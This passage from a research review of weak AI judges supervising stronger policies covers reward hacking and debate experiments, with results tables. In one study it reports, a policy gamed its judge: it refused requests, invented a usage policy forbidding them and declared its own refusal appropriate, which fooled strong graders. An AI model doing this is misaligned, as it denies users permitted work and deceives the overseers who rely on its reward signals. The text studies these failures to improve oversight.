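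Liu, Yu and colleagues tested judges that were sometimes smaller than the policy. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores, from 0 to 9, as correct and trained Qwen3 judges to predict them. Some judges scored answers immediately, and others reasoned first. After training, both kinds agreed with GPT-OSS-120B to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers.

Policies trained under the judges that scored immediately got rising scores from their own judge but falling scores from GPT-OSS-120B, even with a 14B judge and an 8B policy. When the same 8B policy, Llama-3.1-8B, was trained under a 4B judge that reasoned first, it scored very highly with GPT-OSS-120B.

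An 8B policy supervised by a smaller judge learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. Until the researchers read these answers, the judge had appeared able to supervise the larger policy by thinking for longer. The strategy fooled GPT-OSS-120B, although its instructions already contained safeguards against such tricks. It also fooled GPT-4.1 on a creative-writing benchmark, where the policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

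When the judges reasoned, the policy still hacked the reward, but it did so by fooling the model that the researchers had trusted as the standard. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel is harder to fool because its three members come from different model families, but all three are still language models. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's review, nine frontier judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

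### Adversarial help for a weaker judge

The best evidence that a weak judge can reward a stronger model comes from debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge saw only the proposer's answer and argument.

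The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden document to quote from. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program can check. The last column of the table shows how much debate improved the judge's score over consultancy. The score is macro-F1, which weights recognising correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

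| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer solves alone (%) | Judge solves alone (%) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| Programming | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
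| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, and the two small changes are not. With simpler instructions to the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct answers it rejected changed little. Approving fewer wrong answers is the most useful improvement for training, because a policy learns from whatever the judge approves.

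The successful pairings differed from the failures in two ways. First, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the two failed pairings, it was about as good or slightly worse, so it had nothing to add. Second, the successful judges tested the critic's objections, for instance by running through an input that was supposed to break the program. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the GPT-OSS-20B judge did its own checking in 67–82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those it reached with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had written.

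Every model was better at judging an answer than at producing one, as Leike and colleagues had assumed for many tasks. This was also true in the two failed pairings, so it did not predict success on its own. Elasky and colleagues suggest that success depended on the critic's lead over the judge, but with only five pairings, they present this as a hypothesis.

In the successful pairings, a judge that read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as one that also read the rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second proposer that argued for its own answer worked less well than debate.

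### Splitting the judgement or arguing about it

Neither decomposition nor debate has yet kept a weak overseer ahead of a policy that trains against it. Rubrics do make small judges more useful, as Gunjal and colleagues found with their 7B judge. But judges that scored immediately still failed to train good policies when Liu, Yu and colleagues gave them rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B. Checking each criterion in isolation might have worked better, but Mahmoud and colleagues saw only a small change when they isolated criteria, so there is little reason to expect it.

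In debate, the critic reads the answer before deciding what to object to, so it could point out a false statement or a page of padding that no criterion in a fixed rubric covers. A better checker can't catch these problems if it only applies the rubric. Debate also partly decomposes the evaluation, since an objection such as "the program fails on this input" turns a hard question about the whole answer into a small one that a weaker judge can settle. Elasky and colleagues hope that this will carry over to tasks without a clear right answer, but they did not test any.

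Elasky and colleagues' setup is also closer to amplification than most rubric rewards are, because the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the answer and helps a weaker overseer judge that model's work. This comparison is an inference, since they present their work as a study of debate.

They measured verdicts on finished answers and did not train a policy on those verdicts. That can matter a lot, because in the rubric results GPT-4o-mini's verdicts also looked reasonably good until a policy had trained against them for several hundred steps. A policy trained against a critic and a judge would earn rewards for mistakes the critic misses. If the critic is a copy of the policy, those may well be mistakes that neither can recognise, and the judge would have to find them without the critic's help.
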